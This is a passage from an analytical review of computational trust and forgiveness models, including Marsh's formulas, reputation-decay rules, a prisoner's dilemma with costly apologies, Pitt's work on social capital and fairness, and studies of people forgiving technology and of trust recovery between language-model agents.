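Marsh calls the divisor the forgiveness trait, although a higher number means a less forgiving agent. The trait also sets the waiting time and a limit on forgiveness. If trust falls below −(1 − trait), the agent never forgives. This limit is −0.5 for an agent with a trait of 0.5 and −0.1 for one with a trait of 0.9.

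Suppose the threshold is 0.4, earlier trust 0.5, understanding 1, the victim's regret 0.6 and unforgivingness 0.5. The importance of the relationship is 0.4 for friends and 0 for strangers. These invented numbers give the following changes in trust:

| Offender's stated regret | Right after the offence | Later, between friends | Later, between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.54 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
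| 0.5 | −0.09 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.8 | +0.18 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

Under the formulas as written, an offender who professes more regret than the victim feels ends up more trusted than before the offence. Marsh warns that an expression of regret may be insincere, but the formulas don't discount it. They also penalise a stranger, such as a seller, who is sincerely sorry but slightly less sorry than the buyer. That seller loses trust at the stage meant to restore it. Marsh invites designers to replace any part of the calculation, and a cap on the offender's regret would fix the first problem. The second matters more for one-off sales, where the relationship is worth almost nothing to either side.

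Marsh contrasts this gradual recovery with the work of Vasalou and colleagues, in which forgiveness restores trust in one step. That description fits their forgiveness component better than their apology forum, which took longer to work. In *Can We See It?*, another chapter of the same book, Marsh argues that restoring trust in one step works well for human victims if the system gives them the information they need to decide. Marsh also thinks forgiveness suits mistakes better than deliberate betrayals. But the formulas have no separate term for intent, so an agent can tell the two apart only through the regret the offender shows.

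### Forgiving by the clock

The forgiveness factor of Burete and colleagues needs no apology at all. In their simulated market, a buyer's agent scores each contract by adding up the weights of the terms that the seller met: 0.2 for delivery, 0.4 for quality, 0.3 for price and 0.1 for anything else. The seller's new reputation with that buyer is the average of this score and the old reputation. If the two then go three time units without a contract, the agent applies a second rule:

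R(t + Δt) = min{(1 + α)R(t), 1}

Here *R* is the reputation, Δ*t* is the quiet period and α is 0.1. Each quiet period therefore raises the reputation by a tenth, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a seller with a perfect reputation sends the wrong disc, on time and at the right price. The contract scores 0.6 and the seller's reputation falls to 0.8. It returns to 1 after three quiet periods, or nine time units. If a thief meets none of the terms, the thief's reputation falls to 0.5 and also returns to 1, but after eight quiet periods, or 24 time units.

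One argument for letting old mistakes fade is that a seller whom buyers avoid after one bad sale has no chance to show improvement. A rising reputation also gives the seller a reason to try again. But a period without sales is not evidence that the seller has improved. Sales may have stopped because the buyer no longer trusts the seller, in which case the rule counts the buyer's avoidance as forgiveness.

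A seller who steals from a different buyer each time barely needs to wait between thefts. The seller's reputation in the whole market is the average of the buyers' separate records, so with 100 buyers, one theft lowers a perfect reputation from 1 to 0.995. Burete and colleagues say they aim to have agents forget a partner's mistakes over time. Vasalou and Pitt's definition distinguishes forgiving from forgetting, and by that definition the rule is a form of forgetting.

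Burete and colleagues tested the system with two buyers and two sellers, and each buyer signed ten contracts. When one buyer stopped dealing with a seller for three time units, the seller's reputation rose by 10%, as the formula requires. This confirms that the program runs correctly, but they didn't measure whether anyone made better choices because of it.

### What an apology has to cost

Lenaerts and colleagues let pairs of agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round and mutual defection earns 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Before the game, an agent can give up a small amount of its score to propose an agreement to cooperate, and anyone who breaks the agreement owes compensation. Agents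 sometimes do the opposite of what they intended, which represents honest mistakes. Strategies that earn more points spread through a population of 100 agents.

In games without apologies, the most successful strategy proposes an agreement, cooperates until someone breaks it, then defects for the rest of the game. It does better than tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Revenge deters cheating, but it also lets a single mistake end a profitable partnership.

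Lenaerts and colleagues then allowed offenders to apologise at a cost and continue the agreement. With mistakes in a tenth of moves, the result depended on the price:

- Below about 1 point, agents that defect and apologise over and over took over the population. There was less cooperation than under revenge alone.
- Above about 1 point, agents that cooperate and apologise for their mistakes did well, and cooperation rose above the level that revenge had produced.
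- At a very high price, revenge did better again.

The lower threshold follows from the payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points instead of 1. If an apology deducts half a point, the cheat still nets 1.5 and does better than an honest player. If it deducts 1.5, the cheat nets only half a point. Cheats lose these points every time they defect, while honest agents lose them only for an occasional slip. Apologies with a large enough deduction therefore protect victims without anyone having to judge intent, whereas Vasalou and Pitt's program has to judge it.

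Typing an apology on eBay takes little effort and no money. In this model, a site that encouraged buyers to accept such apologies would be worse off than a site with no apologies. This is a good argument for tying forgiveness to a refund or replacement. The model also helps explain Vasalou and colleagues' 2007 finding that victims recovered their trust only when the offender repaired the harm.

The model fits one-off sales less well. Its agents have no reputations, so when two of them will never meet again, neither has any reason to apologise. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that a site like eBay could ask offenders for compensation, and ask for less from those with better reputations. This would benefit honest sellers, but it would also reduce the compensation asked of a thief who had built up a good record with 40 cheap sales.

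Lenaerts and colleagues cite the 2005, 2006 and 2008 papers by Vasalou, Pitt and their collaborators as showing that apology and forgiveness help to repair trust between strangers online. Only the 2008 paper reports an experiment on this, so the evidence is weaker than three citations suggest. Lenaerts and colleagues also compare their own model with the five influences on forgiveness in the 2008 paper. They say the model covers apology and repair and perhaps partly covers the offender's record, but it leaves out severity, intent and past kindness to the victim.

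### What Pitt thinks forgiveness adds to trust

Pitt returned to forgiveness in *The Reinvention of Social Capital for Socio-Technical Systems*, a magazine article written with the psychologist Andrzej Nowak. Pitt and Nowak (2014) begin by observing that most formal models of trust are designed to make trust decisions more accurate. A decision with no possibility of error would not involve trust, so however good the model is, people will sometimes trust the wrong party and need a way to respond.

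The usual response to an offence is to lower the offender's reputation. Pitt and Nowak object that this punishes the offender and informs later decisions, but doesn't repair the decision that has just gone wrong. They call forgiveness the complement of trust and define it as "the willingness to restore a system to a homeostatic equilibrium", roughly a stable working state. This is broader than McCullough's definition, which concerns the victim's motives. It would seem to cover a buyer who goes back to trading normally with a seller but still resents them.

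They also argue that forgiveness strengthens trust in advance, because people take risks more readily when they know that a bad outcome can be repaired. In the earlier example of a purchase that could gain £10 or lose £40, the buyer needed a chance of honesty above 80%. If the buyer expected to recover half of any loss, 67% would be enough. However, it is the refund that lowers the threshold in this example, and forgiveness helps only if it makes sellers more willing to pay one.

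Pitt and Nowak's article describes the fuzzy forgiveness model as having twelve input signals. The 2005 tables have eleven, not counting the judgment of offence, so the later version presumably restored a detail the tables had left out. One input is a past relationship that benefited the victim. Pitt and Nowak treat this as social capital, which in the definition they borrow is an attribute of people that makes them better at solving collective action problems. For example, a student who has often helped teammates has built up goodwill that can help them be forgiven for a late assignment.

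Three other systems in the article also use social capital. In one, which resembles DigitalBlush, people in a shared office agree on rules of etiquette and report breaches anonymously. The system then uses avatars to make offenders more self-aware and to prompt amends such as an apology. In another, electricity meters swap time slots and keep count of favours done and received.

A meter that counts favours is a little at odds with the rest of the article, which criticises managers for measuring everything and social networks for turning friends into numbers. Pitt and Nowak answer that the forgiveness model can put numbers on a relationship while still reasoning about them subjectively and in context.

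### Why he moved on to institutions and fairness

Pitt's chapter *From Trust and Forgiveness to Social Capital and Justice* (2016) is about open systems, in which a component has to rely on others that may be unreliable or have conflicting goals. Pitt starts with trust, which helps a component decide whether to depend on another. He then uses forgiveness to address what should happen when that decision turns out badly, and social capital to address the lasting benefits a good decision can bring. Justice comes last, and is meant to ensure that a group's collective decisions are correct or fair.

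Forgiveness can't settle how a group shares a resource, because it deals with one offender and one victim. Suppose twenty households share a limited supply of electricity. Even if they forgive one another readily, they still have to decide who gets power at six in the evening. Forgiveness also presupposes that somebody broke an existing rule, so the households need another way to make the rules.

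Pitt's approach to rule-making draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. One of Ostrom's principles is that people affected by a rule should help choose it. Vasalou and Pitt's plan to survey students was a modest step in this direction. Pitt and Nowak also want designers to build moral judgments into their systems, an aim that can conflict with Ostrom's principle. In the forgiveness model, for example, the survey would have left most of the tables empty, and the designers would probably have filled in the rest.

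To model fairness, Pitt and colleagues drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's view that a fair distribution must weigh several kinds of legitimate claim. Their program ranks the agents separately under each claim, gives points for each rank, and adds the points up using weights that the agents vote on. Suppose households A, B and C rank in that order by need and in the reverse order by past service to the community. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, and weights of 0.6 for need and 0.4 for service, A gets 1.2, B gets 1.0 and C gets 0.8. If the households vote to swap the weights, C comes first. In simulations, this method distributed resources more fairly than random allocation, rationing or queuing.

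Both systems therefore take past service into account, one as a reason to forgive and the other as a claim on resources. In *Pioneers*, Marsh writes that Pitt's general method is to build artificial societies to test social theories, much as Piolle did with the forgiveness model.

Pitt regarded the forgiveness model as unfinished. A note in the 2016 chapter compares a repaired relationship to a mended bone that aches in cold weather. A future version might let people forgive without quite forgetting, so that they stay cautious when the stakes are high. The buyer who received the wrong disc might buy another £10 record from the same seller but hesitate over a £500 camera.

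### Forgiving machines, and trust between them

In *Forgiveness in human-machine interaction*, Holtzman and Nimrod (2025) asked how people forgive technology that fails them. They define this forgiveness as a shift from negative to positive feelings that lets people keep using the technology without resentment. Because the definition includes continued use, someone who calmly switches to another navigation app has not forgiven the first one. In McCullough's account, by contrast, a victim can forgive an offender and still avoid depending on them.

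They held four online focus groups with 27 people, mostly around 30 years old. Participants weighed an error against the technology's benefits, blamed its makers or themselves, communicated with or about the technology, or accepted its faults. They judged an error by how serious it was and how often it happened, much as victims do in Vasalou and Pitt's work. A device has no intentions to assess, which may be why some participants looked for a human to hold responsible. The study used a small convenience sample, so it can't establish how common each response is.

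Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured how trust between language models recovers after a failure. Four agents play a series of escape games, and each knows the answer to one of four puzzles. An agent can spend one of its four coins to check a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees everyone, a wrong one kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random. Copies of one model control three agents, and a script controls the fourth, including when it is wrong. Chen measured trust by how much less often each model checked its teammates than it did with no memory of earlier games.

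With a reliable teammate, four of the six models cut their checks by roughly 60–85%. When the teammate failed in the first game but was right in the next ten, GPT-5.1 averaged 1.18 checks per game, compared with 0.42 for a teammate who never failed and 2.80 without memory. Its checks therefore fell by about two-thirds as much as they did for a teammate who never failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not reduce its checks at all for the teammate who had failed once. Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms.

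Chen also reports that two failures close together caused more lasting suspicion than two spread apart. The results for the two Claude models show what this means:

| Games in which the teammate failed | Opus 4.6: checks per game | Opus 4.6: share aimed at teammate | Sonnet 4.6: checks per game | Sonnet 4.6: share aimed at teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 12% | 2.20 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.11 | 25% | 2.19 | 25% |
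| 1 and 2 | 2.23 | 53% | 2.13 | 57% |
| 1 and 5 | 2.27 | 37% | 2.11 | 24% |

The spacing of the failures changed whom the models checked but hardly changed the number of checks. Part of the difference in whom they checked may come from the averaging, because the figures for failures in games 1 and 5 include the three games before the second failure. The samples are also small, with ten runs for each pattern of failures. Sonnet checked no more often after one early failure than with a teammate who never failed, so slow recovery isn't universal.

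The scripted teammate can't apologise or make amends, so the models had only its later answers to go on, like a buyer who sees only a seller's record. Withholding trust also had drawbacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept checking a consistently reliable teammate almost as often as it did without memory. In the games with failures, Gemini's agents survived only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered a password.
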